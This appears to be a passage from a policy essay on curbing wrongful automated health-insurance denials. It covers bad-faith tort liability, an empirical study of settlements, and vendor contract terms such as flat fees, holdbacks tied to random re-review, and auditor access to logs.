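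People who buy their own insurance may have stronger remedies under state law. If a state treats an insurer's bad faith as a breach of contract, the customer may recover little more than the policy promised. If the state treats it as a tort, a civil wrong separate from the contract, the customer can also claim for financial losses, legal costs and distress, and sometimes punitive damages. *Good Faith as a Matter of Law* (2023) counts 35 jurisdictions that appear to let customers sue their own insurers for bad faith and 14 that appear to have refused to allow this, though the count may be out of date.

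The threat of tort liability for bad faith has changed how insurers settle claims. Asmat and Tennyson (2014), in *Does the Threat of Insurer Liability for “Bad Faith” Affect Insurance Settlements?*, studied car insurance claims from accidents in 42 states between 1972 and 1997, while courts in one state after another were adopting this liability. Because states changed their rules in different years, they could compare settlements before and after each change with settlements elsewhere. They found that tort liability raised payments and made underpayment less likely, with little evidence that the effect faded.

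The study is good evidence that insurers respond to expected penalties, but bad-faith law may do less about automated health denials than the study suggests. A car crash can involve enough money to interest a lawyer, but few lawyers would take a case over a $140 blood test. If one in every 1,000 wrong denials of a $1,000 claim ended in a bad-faith judgment, the average judgment would have to cost the insurer about $887,000 to cancel its gain from those denials.

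In many states, a customer suing an insurer for bad faith must also show that the denial was unreasonable and that the insurer knew this or recklessly ignored it. An employee's knowledge counts as the company's, but when software rejects claims in bulk, there may be no employee who knows anything about a particular claim. An insurer that never re-reviews its denials can then truthfully say it didn't know how many were wrong. Compulsory audits would remove that excuse, and lawmakers could also treat a refusal to check as recklessness.

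### Contracts that don't reward denials

Governments and employers can act sooner than courts or legislatures by changing how they pay vendors. Mack (2026), an executive at the insurance distributor AmeriLife, argues in *AI is coming to Medicare claims* that when vendors earn a percentage of savings, "no contract language can fully neutralize" the pressure to deny. He is right about the pressure, but a large enough penalty could in principle offset it.

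In the earlier WISeR example, a vendor made $800 after costs on a wrong denial that stood and lost $300 on one that a doctor got reversed. If doctors got half of the wrong denials reversed, a further penalty of $500 per reversal would cancel the vendor's average gain. If they got only a tenth reversed, the penalty would have to be $6,900. The right penalty depends on how many wrong denials go uncontested, which nobody knows in advance, so it is simpler not to pay vendors for denials.

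A flat fee per request removes that reward but can give vendors a reason to approve everything. If a denial takes $150 of a clinician's time and an approval costs almost nothing, a vendor paid $50 for either loses about $100 on each denial and keeps nearly $50 on each approval. Medicare's regular contractors avoid this problem because the government covers the cost of their reviews. A buyer that covers those costs could also hold back part of the payment and release it based on a random re-review that counts both wrong approvals and wrong denials. The amount held back has to be large enough to influence the vendor, unlike the adjustment for WISeR's quality score, which is at most 10% of the fee.

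The contract should also forbid the vendor from paying staff bonuses based on denials, require it to give notice before changing a threshold, and give auditors access to logs and training data. EPIC urged federal officials to consider testing and disclosure requirements for agencies adopting new technology. Its own 14-month investigation of automated systems in Washington, DC, had shown how hard it can be to find out which ones a government is using.

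These terms change the vendor's incentives but not the insurer's. An insurer that keeps the savings can pay a flat fee and still renew the contract of whichever vendor denies the most, which gives vendors a reason to deny more. Regulators could re-review samples of decisions from competing vendors to see whether the insurer was choosing the most accurate vendor or the one that saved it the most money.
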